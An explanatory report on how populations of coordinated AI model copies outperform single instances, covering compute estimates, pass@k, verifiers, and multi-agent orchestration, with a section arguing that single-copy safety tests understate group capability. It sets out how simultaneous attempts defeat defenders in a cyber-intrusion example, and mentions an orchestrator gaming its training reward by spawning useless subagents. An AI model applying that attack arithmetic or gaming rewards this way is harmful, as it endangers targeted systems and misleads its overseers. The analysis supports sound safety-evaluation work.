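# What many coordinated copies of one AI model can do that a single copy cannot

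## Copies of a model and what it means for a group of them to be capable

When a company such as OpenAI or Anthropic offers a chatbot to the public, thousands of copies of the same large AI model answer different people at the same time, with no contact between them. Software can also coordinate copies on a single job by splitting it up, passing messages between them and having some check the others' work. Depending on the task, such a group may be able to do things that a single copy cannot, or it may only do the same things faster. The difference matters for safety because developers mostly judge how dangerous a model is by testing one copy of it.

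### Models, instances and agents

A model is a very long list of numbers, called parameters, together with the recipe for using them. During training, a cluster of computers goes through trillions of words of text and adjusts the parameters a little at a time, so that the model gets better at predicting what comes next. After that the parameters stay fixed. To use the model, an operator loads them onto chips and feeds in some text, and the model produces more text, one word fragment (a token) at a time.

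An instance is one running copy of a model. Each instance has its own share of computing time and its own context, which is the text it works from (instructions, documents and its own earlier output). Two instances of the same model differ only in their contexts and in the randomness with which each picks its next token. One instance receives nothing that another has worked out unless software copies the text into its context. A population is all the instances working on a task, whether or not they communicate.

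On its own, an instance only turns text into text. To act in the world, it needs tools, such as a memory, a web browser or a computer interface, and code that connects them to the model. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) calls the tools and code together "scaffolding". An agent is an instance that runs in a loop inside this scaffolding, so that it can act, see what happened and act again. The glossary of *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) lists delegating tasks to other agents alongside creating files and taking actions on the web as things an agent does, and in that sense contact with other instances is another tool.

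The same parameters can behave quite differently in a different scaffold. *Questionnaire Responses Do not Capture the Safety of AI Agents* (2026) argues that inferring an agent's behaviour from the bare model's answers relies on a strong and unsubstantiated assumption, since the two may differ in their inputs, outputs, interactions and internal processing. That argument concerns a single agent, and going from one agent to a thousand changes the inputs again, because much of what each instance reads now comes from other instances.

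### What another copy costs

Training is expensive and happens once. After that, each additional copy needs only chip time to run, and a short calculation gives a rough estimate of how many copies a developer can afford.

A model has N parameters, and its training text contains D tokens. Producing one token takes about 2N arithmetic operations, because each parameter is used in one multiplication and one addition. Training takes about 6N operations per token, because after each prediction the computer also works backwards through the network to find how to adjust each parameter, which takes about twice as many operations as the forward pass. These factors come from *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020) and *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), the paper that introduced GPT-3, and researchers still use them. Some newer models send each token through only part of the network.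 *Hugging Carbon* (2026) explains that for these models, N counts only the parameters active for a given token.

A whole training run therefore takes about 6ND operations. A cluster that finished it in T seconds was doing 6ND/T operations a second. Set the same cluster to generating text, at 2N operations a token, and it produces

(6ND / T) ÷ 2N = 3D / T tokens per second.

The model's size, N, cancels out because a bigger model takes more compute to run but also needs a proportionally bigger cluster to train in the same time. If training covers 15 trillion tokens in 100 days (8.64 million seconds), the same cluster can then generate about 5.2 million tokens a second. That is enough to run about 100,000 instances as soon as training ends, each generating 50 tokens a second, several times faster than a person reads. The proof in OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026)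 came from a group of roughly 10,000 concurrent agents, which would use about a tenth of that capacity.

The calculation's biggest omission makes its answer too high. Chips do less useful arithmetic when they generate text than when they train, but the calculation assumes they do the same amount. In training, a chip can process long stretches of text in parallel. In generation, tokens come one after another, and for each one the chip has to fetch the parameters and the instance's stored context from memory. *Is a compute crunch coming?*, published by Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in AI, models this for Kimi K2.6, a Chinese model with a trillion parameters, and finds that memory traffic rather than arithmetic limits the speed of generation. One fetch of the parameters can serve hundreds of instances at once, but each instance's context needs its own fetch, so long contexts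 slow generation down. Epoch AI estimates that the Blackwell chips Nvidia had in the field at the end of 2025 could produce between 500 million and 20 billion output tokens a second from this model, depending on how much text each request carries. Agents carry long records of their past steps, which puts them towards the low end of that range. If generation gets only a tenth as much useful arithmetic out of the chips as training did, the 100,000 instances in the example become 10,000.

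The estimate also leaves out reinforcement learning, a later stage of training in which the model generates many answers, software scores them, and the parameters shift towards the better ones. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) puts the computation for each token of those answers at about 10N, which covers one forward pass to generate the token, another to compare it with a reference model, and the usual training computation. If a developer runs this stage afterwards on the same cluster, the hardware is the same and the estimate doesn't change. Fitting both stages into the same 100 days requires a larger cluster, which could run more copies.

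A different method gives numbers at least as large. In October 2025, Epoch AI's *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy* combined reports about OpenAI's chips with figures on ChatGPT's use and estimated that GPT-5 was generating about 19 trillion tokens a day. At 50 tokens a second, that is over four million instances running continuously. Epoch AI converted the tokens into human working days and got about 7 million "digital workers", but the 90% interval runs from 400,000 to around 300 million, so only the rough order of magnitude is informative. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* puts OpenAI's chip fleet at the equivalent of 1.7 million H100s (an Nvidia chip used as the common unit) in 2025, up from 103,000 in 2023.

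The 7 million figure holds only for tasks that AI can already do. Multiplying copies gives a quantity of labour, but doesn't show whether that labour adds up to anything a single copy couldn't have produced.

### Three senses of "can do more"

A group of instances can finish a task sooner than one instance can. If a hundred instances each read a hundredth of a large body of code, they may finish in an hour, while one instance would need four days. A group can also do more tasks at once, as when a hundred instances help a hundred unrelated customers. AI Impacts' *Coordinated human action as example of superhuman intelligence* calls this aggregation and gives the example of a large accounting firm. Finally, a group can complete a task that one instance would never complete, however long it worked.

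In principle, a single instance could do almost anything a group does by playing each part in turn and keeping notes, but this depends heavily on the notes. A context has a limited length, so an instance on a very long job has to keep compressing its record of what it has done, and details get lost. An early mistake also stays in the record and influences later steps, while a fresh instance starts without it. Experiments are needed to find out how often these problems stop a single instance from ever finishing.

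Some tasks also depend on timing. *Safety Cases* (2024), an early and detailed treatment of how developers might justify the safety of advanced AI, describes a scenario in which many AI systems launch cyberattacks at the same moment, leaving defenders no time to tighten their controls after each failure. A single instance making the same attempts one by one would meet a better defence each time, so extra time would not help it. Deadlines have a similar effect, because a group may finish a task before the result becomes worthless when a single instance would be too slow.

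The philosopher Nick Bostrom drew a related distinction between three forms of superintelligence in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. A speed superintelligence does what a human mind does, but much faster. A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller intellects whose combined performance far exceeds that of any existing mind or organisation across many general fields. A quality superintelligence is at least as fast as a human mind and qualitatively much more intelligent, roughly as humans are compared with other animals. Bostrom argued that the three differ in what they can do directly, their "direct reach", but that each could eventually create the others, so their "indirect reach" is the same.

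*Superintelligence 5*, a reading-group guide to that chapter, uses internet search to show how speed and numbers differ. Someone who thinks and types ten times faster finds a fact in a tenth of the time, while ten people searching at normal speed find it only a little sooner than one would. More people help only if the task can be divided, and they have to spend time communicating. The guide therefore concludes that a fast mind should be able to do anything a comparable collective can, except that groups of people often bring together different knowledge and approaches. Copies of one model start with the same knowledge, so they have less of that advantage than a human team.

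Bostrom classifies systems by where their power comes from, whereas the three senses above classify results. Copies working together on one job are a collective, whether or not they amount to a superintelligence of any kind. They may also be fast. The AI 2027 *Compute Forecast* projects that a leading company at the end of 2027 will be able to run about a million copies at 50 times human thinking speed on 6% of its computing power. In any particular case, it is uncertain whether many copies of today's model can get results that would otherwise require a better one.

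### Four set-ups to compare

If a thousand agents solve a problem that one agent failed to solve, the cause may be that they worked as a group, or just that they used a thousand times the computing. Even small changes to a single agent raise this difficulty. *Improving Environment-Agnostic Agents* (2026) tested OpenAI's coding agent Codex on ARC-AGI-3, a set of small interactive puzzle games, and had it stop and report when it ran into difficulty. Average scores went up, but so did the computing used, and the different scaffolds ranked in the same order by score as by cost. The extra computing may explain the higher scores, or the cause may run partly the other way, since an agent that gets further has more levels to spend computing on.

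The difference in token use is far larger for groups, and we need four set-ups to distinguish between the explanations. The figures below assume a normal token budget (the total text a run may generate) of one million tokens and a group of a thousand copies.

| Set-up | What runs | Token budget |
|---|---|---|
| One instance, normal budget | One agent | 1 million |
| One instance, whole budget | One agent that keeps going | 1 billion |
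| Independent copies | 1,000 agents with no contact | 1 billion |
| Coordinated copies | 1,000 agents that divide work or share results | 1 billion |

When a single instance gets the whole computing budget, any improvement over its normal performance comes from the extra computing alone. The difference between the normal instance and many independent copies is the gain from repetition. That gain is usable only with a verifier, a procedure such as a proof checker or a test suite that picks the right answer out of a thousand. The difference between the normal instance and coordinated copies combines every cause of improvement, so an engineer learns little from it. But anyone who relies on a test of one instance needs this number, because it measures how far the test understates what the coordinated copies can do.

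The remaining pairs are equal-budget comparisons, in which one instance and several get the same total number of tokens. Comparing one long run with independent copies tests whether it is better to keep working or to start afresh many times. Comparing one long run with coordinated copies tests whether organising several copies works better than letting one continue. Comparing independent with coordinated copies isolates the value of communication, which can be negative because agents spend tokens on messages that they could have spent on the problem.

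A single instance takes much longer to use a token budget than a group working in parallel. At 50 tokens a second, it would take about five and a half hours to write a million tokens and 231 days to write a billion. Few people will wait that long to compare one instance with a large group, so when a group succeeds in a day, it often remains unknown whether one instance with the whole budget would eventually have succeeded too. A token budget also counts only what the instances write, so it leaves out the considerable computing that a thousand agents use to read one another's messages.

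### Inability arguments

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough in a stated setting. Regulators have long asked for them in fields such as nuclear power and aviation. The simplest kind for AI is an inability argument, which is that the model is safe to deploy because it cannot carry out a given harmful task. *Safety case template for frontier AI* (Goemans, Buhl and colleagues, 2024) phrases the claim as "the system is not capable of X, even absent any safeguards". *Safety Cases* compares this to a diamond that is safe because the robber is an infant. According to *Towards evaluations-based safety cases for AI scheming* (2024), developers were relying mainly on inability arguments at the end of 2024.

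In their template, Goemans and colleagues work through an example in which a technical person without security expertise uses a model to find and exploit weaknesses in critical infrastructure. Nobody can test that directly, so evaluators use proxy tasks, in this case exercises where the solver has to recover a hidden string from a prepared system. If the model cannot raise such a person's score to the level of a cybersecurity apprentice, the developer concludes that it cannot enable the real attack either. This conclusion holds only if the evaluators got the model's best performance. The template calls for repeated rounds of better prompts, tools, scaffolds and further training on examples, but it does not include the number of copies among the things to vary.

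An argument that an AI system is incapable of serious harm can cover a group of copies. A scaffold can hold a thousand instances, and an evaluator who tested that scaffold would have tested the group. But the usual evidence measures whether "a model" can solve a task, which in practice tends to mean one agent at a time, even though many copies will run once the model is deployed. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) gives a sample argument in which the system is widely deployed to many users but is not capable enough to cause serious harm even if it tried. In that conclusion, "the system" has to include everything those users can run together, which tests of a single instance would not cover.

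The researchers who developed these arguments saw at least part of the problem. Goemans and colleagues leave larger and more frequent attacks to future work. *Safety Cases* states directly that its standard arguments are generally impractical to apply to large collections of AI systems, and that a large collection might develop a bioweapon by sharing insights even if no single member could. One of its suggestions is to measure how the quality of such work changes as the number of systems rises from 10 to 100 to 1,000. How much this matters for a given task depends on which sense of "more" applies. If a group would only be faster, a single instance's failure with an ample budget and many tries is good evidence that the group would fail too. The same failure is very weak evidence about the group if the group can finish a task that one instance never would.

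## Many independent attempts at the same task

The simplest way to use many copies is to give them all the same task, let them work without contact, and keep the best result. Suppose one attempt succeeds with probability p and fails with probability 1 − p. Copies without contact make their random choices separately, so the probability that all k of them fail is (1 − p) multiplied by itself k times. The probability that at least one succeeds, which researchers call pass@k, is therefore

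pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

If the chance p that a single attempt succeeds is 0.5%, a hundred attempts have a 39% chance of producing at least one success. With 1,000 attempts, the chance that all fail is 0.995^1000, or about 0.7%, so pass@1000 is about 99.3%. When p is small, the result depends almost entirely on the product of p and the number of attempts k, so a task with a tenth of the success rate needs about ten times as many copies to have the same chance of at least one success.

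One instance that starts afresh a thousand times is as likely to succeed at least once as a thousand copies that each try once, but it takes a thousand times as long. Running the attempts in parallel therefore makes a group faster without giving it a new kind of ability. Even so, a group may be almost certain to complete a task that a tester has seen a single attempt fail.

### Estimating pass@k

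Evaluators don't know p. They run n attempts at a task, count c successes, and have to estimate pass@k from those two numbers. Putting c/n into the formula in place of p gives an answer that is too low on average. The failure probability (1 − p)^k is a curve that bends upwards, so guessing p slightly too low adds more to the estimated failure than guessing it slightly too high takes away. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021) introduced the estimator that is now standard:

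pass@k ≈ 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

Here C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k things from n, so the fraction is the share of all possible groups of k attempts that contain no success. If one of ten attempts succeeds and k = 5, half of all groups of five include the successful attempt, so the estimate is 50%, whereas putting the 10% success rate into the simple formula gives 41%. The estimator is unbiased, meaning it is right on average over many repetitions of the experiment, but it works only when k is no larger than n.

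### Why measured curves rise slowly

Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024) report the best-known measurements in *Large Language Monkeys*. They drew 10,000 independent answers per problem from two of Meta's Llama 3 models, on school and competition mathematics, formal proofs and competitive programming. They also had DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct, a Chinese coding model, attempt each task in SWE-bench Lite, a set of real bug reports from open-source software, up to 250 times. They measured coverage, the share of problems that at least one attempt solves, which equals pass@k averaged over the problems.

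On SWE-bench Lite, coverage, the share of issues solved by at least one attempt, rose from 15.9% with one attempt to 56% with 250. The best single-attempt system at the time scored 43%. Some of the steepest gains came from very weak models. The tiny Pythia-160M went from 0.27% coverage on competition mathematics with one attempt to 57% with 10,000. Repeated attempts could also be cheaper than using a better model. With five attempts per issue, the DeepSeek model solved 29.6% of the SWE-bench issues for a total of $10.80, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved 26.7% for $51 with one attempt per issue.

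These gains are large, but they come far more slowly than the formula suggests. At a success rate of 15.9%, 250 attempts should almost never all fail. But the formula holds for one task with one success rate, and a benchmark mixes tasks with very different rates. If every task has a rate of 0.5%, a thousand attempts solve 99.3% of them. If half the tasks have a rate of 1% and the other half a rate of zero, the average is the same, but a thousand attempts solve only half. Bay and Yearick (2026) prove in *When More Sampling Hurts* that putting the average rate into the formula gives an upper bound on coverage, and that real coverage falls further below this bound the more the rates vary.

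Brown and colleagues found that many of their curves approximately followed a power law. In *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) explained why. Using the earlier data for the Pythia models on 128 mathematics problems, they confirmed that the chance of failing each problem falls exponentially with the number of attempts, as the formula requires. But the average chance of failure across all the problems falls much more slowly, roughly as k^(−b) for some constant b.

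After k attempts, almost all tasks with success rates well above 1/k are solved, and almost all tasks with rates far below 1/k remain unsolved. The unsolved share therefore depends on how many tasks have success rates close to zero. Schaeffer and colleagues proved that the power law appears when the density of tasks with success rate p is proportional to p^(b−1) near zero and, under mild conditions, only then. For a single task with p = 0.5%, every 140 or so extra attempts halve the chance that all attempts fail. For a benchmark with b = 0.5, each halving of the unsolved share requires quadrupling the total number of attempts.

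This makes it hard to predict what a thousand copies will do from a handful of tries. Kazdan, Sullivan and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models*, get better forecasts than earlier methods by assuming that success rates follow a beta distribution, a flexible family of curves, and by using most of the test attempts on the hardest problems. But the forecast depends on that assumption, because sixteen tries can barely distinguish a task the model never solves from one it solves once in a thousand attempts. With a thousand copies, the chance that at least one solves the second kind of task is 63%.

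Singh and Singh (2026) show in *What Fixed-Rollout pass@k Evaluations Can Identify* that removing this uncertainty requires more tries per task, not more tasks. In one of the four sets of results they used from Brown and colleagues, the results that 16 tries per problem would give are compatible with failure rates at 1,000 tries that differ by a factor of more than 2,600. In another set, the factor is only 1.5.

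### Repeated attempts by stronger models

Repeated attempts still help stronger models, but the gains level off sooner than they did with earlier ones. Epoch AI's *Less than 70% of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models* (2025) reports 32 runs of GPT-5 on 290 unpublished and very hard mathematics problems. One run solved 29% on average, and the 32 together solved 46%. Going from one run to two added 5.4 percentage points, while going from 16 to 32 added only 1.5. Epoch AI then picked ten problems that no run of any model had solved and gave GPT-5 another hundred tries at each, but it solved none of them.

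Epoch AI guessed from the shrinking gains that GPT-5 would level off below 50%. The extra thousand tries are weaker evidence for this than they seem. If a solution takes ten steps and the model gets each right half the time, one attempt has a 1 in 1,024 chance of success. If all ten problems were like that, all thousand tries would still fail more than a third of the time.

The most demanding recent test is *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026), which asked models to prove or disprove 68 open conjectures associated with the mathematician Paul Erdős. The models had to write their proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. With one attempt per conjecture and a $300 limit, a pre-release version of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra resolved two, and four other models resolved none. Further attempts, which were less systematic and many of which had larger budgets, brought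 GPT-6 Astra's total to five.

| Conjecture | Successful attempts | Cost of each success |
|---|---|---|
| #74 | 6 of 6 | $47 to $271 |
| #126 | 4 of 4 | $154 to $249 |
| #1 | 2 of 4 | $405 and $1,384 |
| #548 | 1 of 3 | $363 |
| #571 | 1 of 3 | $617 |
| 56 others | 0 of 172 | – |

The model solved the first two conjectures every time, so repetition added nothing for those. Every success on the other three cost more than $300, so with a $300 cap on each attempt the total would have stayed at two. The gain came from letting attempts run longer, perhaps together with trying more than once. *OEIS Open* (Adamczewski, 2026) reports a similar benefit from longer attempts on easier open conjectures about integer sequences. Within single attempts, the share solved rose by about ten percentage points for each tenfold increase in spending, with no clear plateau at $200.

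The 172 failures don't rule out a low success rate on those 56 conjectures. If the rate were 1% on each, there would still be an 18% chance that all 172 attempts would fail. A thousand attempts at each conjecture would then solve nearly all of them, for up to $300,000 per conjecture at the $300 cap per attempt. The failures are also consistent with a success rate of zero on every conjecture, and nobody has yet published the experiment that would distinguish between these possibilities.

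### Finding the right answer among the attempts

Pass@k counts a task as solved if any of k attempts is right, but the group can use the right answer only if a verifier identifies it. For a proof in Lean, this takes little compute and is nearly certain to be accurate. Adamczewski and Bloom still ran their checker in a sealed environment, where a model could not alter the statement it was supposed to prove or add an assumption. Such precautions matter more as attempts multiply, because a flaw that one attempt in a thousand would exploit will probably be exploited at least once in a thousand attempts.

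Many tasks have no such checker, and the usual substitute is a majority vote, which picks the answer the copies give most often. Brown and colleagues tested voting on competition mathematics with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, and also tested selection by a reward model, a second model trained to score answers. As the number of attempts rose from 100 to 10,000, coverage, the share of problems that at least one attempt solved, rose from 82.9% to 98.4%. The share of problems for which their best selection method chose a correct answer rose from 40.5% to 41.4%.

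The accuracy of voting levels off because more votes only make it clearer which answer the model gives most often. Suppose a model gives the right answer to a question 20% of the time and one particular wrong answer 30% of the time, with the rest scattered among many others. Ten votes might pick the right answer by luck, but a thousand will almost certainly pick the wrong one, even though about 200 of the copies got it right. If the wrong answers were all scattered, the right answer would win with 20%. Over a whole benchmark, accuracy therefore settles at the share of problems where the model's most common answer is correct.

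Bay and Yearick had a small Llama model answer each of 500 competition problems 256 times. At least one answer was correct on 88% of the problems. Choosing the most common answer solved only 45%, a level it reached by about 64 answers. On more than half of the problems solved this way, the model was right less than half the time, so voting helps when the wrong answers are scattered. But copies of one model often give the same wrong answer, and when that answer is more common than the right one, adding copies doesn't help.

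The number of votes needed to settle on an answer depends on how far ahead the leading answer is. *Sample Complexity and Representation Ability of Test-time Scaling Paradigms* (2025) proves that this number grows as one over the square of the lead, so a lead of ten percentage points needs roughly a hundred votes and a lead of one point needs about ten thousand. Extra votes do harm when the leading answer is wrong. *When Self-Consistency Backfires* (2026) found that for small models, voting over 64 answers did worse than a single answer on most of the hard science problems it tested. Obvious signals, such as how much the first few answers agree, didn't reliably show which problems to vote on.

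The same gap appears outside mathematics. *ScaleDiag* (2026) tested models on finding the right place to click on a computer screen. The share of cases where at least one of eight tries was right was 5 to 11 percentage points higher than single-answer accuracy. Choosing the most central of the eight locations changed accuracy by −1.4 to +0.3 percentage points, because in the cases gained from extra tries, often only one or two of the eight were right.

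A better judge could recover some of the correct answers that voting misses by assessing the reasoning, which a vote over final answers ignores. Brown and colleagues read 105 worked solutions that led to correct answers on school mathematics problems and found the reasoning sound in over 90% of them, including on problems the model rarely solved.

### Verifiers that make mistakes

Verifiers that are usually right, such as the tests programmers write for their code, fall between a proof checker and a vote in reliability. If a verifier rejects some correct answers, the copies mostly just need more attempts, unless it rejects every correct one. More attempts can't make up for a verifier that accepts wrong answers, because those errors limit how often the final answer is correct.

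To see why, let t be the probability that the verifier accepts a correct answer and f the probability that it accepts a wrong one. Among the answers it accepts, the share that is correct is

tp / (tp + f(1 − p))

and k appears nowhere in this expression. Take p = 0.5% again, with a verifier that accepts every correct answer and 1% of wrong ones. Of every thousand attempts, about five are correct and pass, and about ten are wrong and pass. A user who takes any accepted answer gets a correct one only a third of the time, whether there were a thousand copies or a million. With a verifier that accepts one wrong answer in ten thousand, the figure is 98%. The rarer the correct answers are, the better the verifier has to be, and these are the tasks for which people would want a thousand copies in the first place.

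Wrong acceptances have little effect when there are few attempts. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (2026) proves that they lower the success rate of k attempts by at most k times f, on average over the tasks. With an f of 0.1%, ten attempts lose at most one percentage point. A verifier can therefore do well in a small trial and still make too many errors for a large group.

In *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) let models retry short programming tasks until a program passed the ordinary tests, then ran a much more thorough hidden set. Weaker models produced more programs that passed the first set and failed the second. For several of them, even unlimited attempts couldn't match a single attempt by GPT-4o, then one of the strongest models available. The earlier finding that many tries by a cheap model can beat one try by a better model therefore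 depends on having a verifier that catches the cheap model's mistakes.

### Zero success rates and costly failures

If p is zero, pass@k is zero for any k. Every Pythia model that Brown and colleagues tested scored zero on competitive programming after 10,000 attempts per problem, which they attributed to how little code the models had seen in training. Singh and Singh found that a much stronger model, Llama-3-70B-Instruct, still left 87 of 140 programming problems unsolved after 10,000 attempts at each. The model may have a tiny but nonzero chance of solving some of those, but in practice this matters only to someone who can run many more attempts or save the correct steps from failed attempts for later ones to build on.

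The formula also assumes that failures do no harm. Stroebl and colleagues reran their experiment with a penalty for each wrong program that passed the tests. When the penalty was four times the value of a correct program, the best number of attempts was five or fewer for all four models they examined, even if computing cost nothing. With a high enough penalty, it was best to make no attempts. The first few attempts solve the easy tasks, and a program that passes the tests on the remaining hard tasks is more likely to be wrong.

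In a computer intrusion, a failed attempt may alert the defender. Suppose each attempt breaks in with probability 0.5% and sets off an alarm with probability 5%, and the first alarm ends the campaign. The chance of ever getting in is then 0.5 / (0.5 + 5), or about 9%, however many copies the attacker has. If failures had no consequences, the chance of getting in at least once in a thousand attempts would be 99.3%. The 9% figure applies when the attempts come one after another. If all thousand start before anyone can respond to the first alarm, as in the simultaneous attacks described earlier, the chance is again 99.3%.

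## How copies are organised to divide work and share results

Copies that never communicate can't build on one another's work. If one attempt at a proof gets only the first half right and another only the second half, both fail. Coordination lets one copy start from what another has finished, and lets a group work with more material than fits in a single context. But the messages use tokens, and one bad instruction can waste the work of many copies.

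### The steps of a coordinated run

Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system* describes the 2025 Research feature of the company's chatbot, Claude. If a user asks for all the board members of the information technology companies in the S&P 500, a lead agent, or orchestrator, plans the search and splits it into tasks. Subagents then search the web at the same time, each in its own context, and report what they find. The lead agent either sends out more subagents or writes the answer. Once the answer is written, another agent matches its claims to their sources. Groups of agents that write software follow much the same steps, any of which can fail.

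Orchestrators often misjudge how finely to split a task. Early versions of Anthropic's orchestrator sometimes created 50 subagents for a simple question, so the company added guidelines to the orchestrator's instructions: one agent to look up a fact, two to four subagents for a comparison, and more than ten for complex research. Wilson Lin's *Towards self-driving codebases* reports the opposite problem at Cursor, which makes AI programming tools. Agents told to generate "many tasks" produced only a few, while asking for 20 to 100 made them much more ambitious.

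The lead agent then assigns the parts to subagents, which have only its instructions to work from. When Anthropic's lead agent wrote little more than "research the semiconductor shortage", one subagent looked into the car industry's 2021 chip crisis while two others both investigated supply chains in 2025. Anthropic found that each subagent needs an objective, a report format, guidance on tools and sources, and clear limits to its task.

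Agents may not stop when they should. Some of Anthropic's agents kept searching after they had enough results, or searched endlessly for sources that didn't exist. The lead agent could also lose its plan, because the system cuts off any context beyond 200,000 tokens, so it saves the plan to external memory before creating subagents.

Agents learn about each other's work only through the reports they post. A short report may leave out something important, but too much reporting also causes problems. Anthropic's early agents, for example, distracted each other with constant updates. At Cursor, each worker writes a single handoff report when it finishes, covering what it did, what it found, where it departed from the task and any remaining concerns.

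Checking work can delay the whole group. Cursor once had a single agent, the integrator, review and combine the work of hundreds of others, and work piled up waiting for it. Cursor also tried requiring error-free code before every commit (a saved change to the shared code). One typo could then halt everything, because many agents left their own tasks to fix it and got in each other's way. Cursor removed the integrator and accepted a small, steady rate of errors, which later agents repaired. This works for code partly because a compiler automatically detects many mistakes, while no comparable tool detects false statements in a research summary.

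The lead agent merges research findings by reading the reports and writing one answer. Code is harder to merge, because two agents may have changed the same lines in incompatible ways. The number of changes can also overwhelm the tools. Anthropic found that source control, the software that tracks and combines changes, became its biggest development bottleneck when merges per day grew more than tenfold.

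Finally, the group has to reassign agents that have finished. In one of Cursor's designs, a new round couldn't start until the slowest worker had finished. In a later design, planners received each handoff as it arrived and could issue new tasks immediately.

### Three forms of organisation

The simplest form is an orchestrator with subagents that report only to it, as in Anthropic's Research feature. Cursor uses a tree. A root planner splits the goal among subplanners, which may split their parts again, and workers at the bottom write the code. In a forum, agents of equal rank post messages that all of them can read. Google's *Swarm (/swarm)* describes a version of this in the company's programming tool Antigravity, where named agents coordinate on a message board and a verifier checks their work.

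These forms differ most in how communication grows with the size of the group. If each of n agents keeps in direct contact with all the others, each has n − 1 partners. Multiplying n by n − 1 counts every link twice, once from each end, so the group needs

n(n − 1)/2 links.

That makes 45 links for 10 agents, 4,950 for 100 and 499,500 for 1,000.

An orchestrator with n subagents needs only n links, and each round takes 2n messages (n instructions and n reports). But all the reports go into the orchestrator's context, so 200 reports of 1,000 tokens each would fill a context of 200,000 tokens.

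A tree avoids this limit. If every planner has ten agents directly below it, 1,000 workers need 111 planners (100, then 10, then the root) and 1,110 links, and no planner reads more than ten reports a round. But a fact that one worker finds may have to pass through three reports on the way up and three instructions on the way down to reach a worker in another branch, and any of the six agents that write these messages may leave it out.

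If each of n agents on a forum writes one post a round and reads everyone else's, each round involves n(n − 1) readings. With 1,000 agents and posts of 200 tokens, a single round would fill an agent's 200,000-token context. Agents on a large forum therefore have to skip most posts.

| Form | Who holds the plan | Messages in a round | Where the group catches errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Orchestrator with subagents | The orchestrator | 2n, all through one context | At the orchestrator, or at a final checker |
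| Tree of planners and workers | The root for the whole, each planner for its part | About 2n, with only a few per planner | At the planner that set the task, and in tests of the shared code |
| Peers on a forum | Nobody, unless the agents agree on one | n posts, up to n(n − 1) readings | Wherever another agent happens to read the post |

An orchestrator's bad plan affects every subagent, and none of them sees enough of the whole task to notice. In a tree, a subplanner's bad decision at first affects only its own branch, but two subplanners can make incompatible choices without either finding out. On a forum, any agent could notice an error, but none is assigned to look for one.

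### What separate contexts gain and lose

A group can read far more than one instance can hold in its context. A hundred subagents that each read 150,000 tokens take in 15 million, which is 75 times the capacity of a 200,000-token context. If each sends back a 1,000-token report, the orchestrator reads only 100,000 tokens.

A single instance could work through the same 15 million tokens in sequence, but it would lose details each time it compressed its notes. Moonshot, the Chinese company that makes the Kimi model, gave this loss as a reason for using groups when it announced its Kimi swarm. Subagents' reports also lose information, but each subagent summarises only once and focuses on one narrow question.

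Separate contexts also let agents specialise. Lin (2026), in *Agent swarms and the new model economics*, argues that a lone agent on a long job either concentrates on the current piece and loses track of the goal, or focuses on the goal and does the piece badly. Cursor's tree uses separate agents for planning and writing code, so no agent has to keep track of both the goal and the current piece. Lin suspects that this separation, more than working in parallel, is why swarms can take on larger jobs. If so, one instance that played each role in turn, with a fresh context for each, should get much of the same benefit, but more slowly.

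When agents have separate contexts, a fact may never reach the agent that needs it. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) measured this with a test that psychologists use on human groups. Four agents had to choose between two options, such as two candidates for a job. The facts known to all four favoured the worse option, but the facts each known to only one agent favoured the better one when combined. A single agent with all the facts chose correctly nearly every time. Groups running Claude Mythos 5 did so about 85% of the time, and groups running other Claude models only 17% to 36%. As in human groups, some agents never mentioned what only they knew, and others gave way once the rest seemed to agree.

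### Research systems from Anthropic and Moonshot

In Anthropic's tests of its Research feature, a group with Claude Opus 4 as lead and the smaller Claude Sonnet 4 as subagents scored 90.2% higher than Opus 4 working alone. In one task, the group found the board members of S&P 500 companies, while the lone agent failed because it searched slowly, one step at a time. But Anthropic reports that agents typically use about four times as many tokens as a chat, and groups of agents about fifteen times as many. On BrowseComp, which tests finding obscure information on the web, the number of tokens alone explained 80% of the variation in performance, so much of the 90.2% gain may come from the group using more tokens.

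Anthropic steers its lead agent with written instructions, whereas Moonshot used reinforcement learning to train Kimi K2.5, released in January 2026, as an orchestrator that delegates to subagents. Among the industrial systems covered by the survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* (2026), it was the only one whose developer had disclosed training the orchestrator this way. According to the technical report, *Kimi K2.5* (2026), this training changed only the orchestrator, while the subagents ran on fixed, earlier versions of the model. Training the orchestrator and subagents together would have been unstable, partly because a wrong final answer doesn't show which subagent made the mistake.

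An orchestrator in training may settle into doing everything itself, which Moonshot calls serial collapse. Rewarding it for creating subagents counters this, but then it can collect the reward by creating dozens of them with nothing useful to do. Moonshot therefore used a reward with three parts:

reward = r_perf + λ₁ r_parallel + λ₂ r_finish

r_perf measures the quality of the final result, r_parallel rewards creating subagents, and r_finish rewards subtasks that the subagents complete. The weights λ₁ and λ₂ shrink to zero during training, so by the end the reward depends only on the quality of the final result.

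Moonshot also limited each run by its "critical steps". For every stage of a run, these are the orchestrator's own steps plus those of the slowest subagent:

critical steps = sum over all stages of (S_main + the largest S_sub)

Suppose the orchestrator takes one step to launch ten subagents, of which nine need 5 steps and one needs 30. The subagents do 75 steps of work, but the stage counts as 31 critical steps. If the orchestrator split the same work evenly, no subagent would need more than 8 steps, and the stage would count as 9. Creating more subagents lowers the count only if it shortens the longest part.

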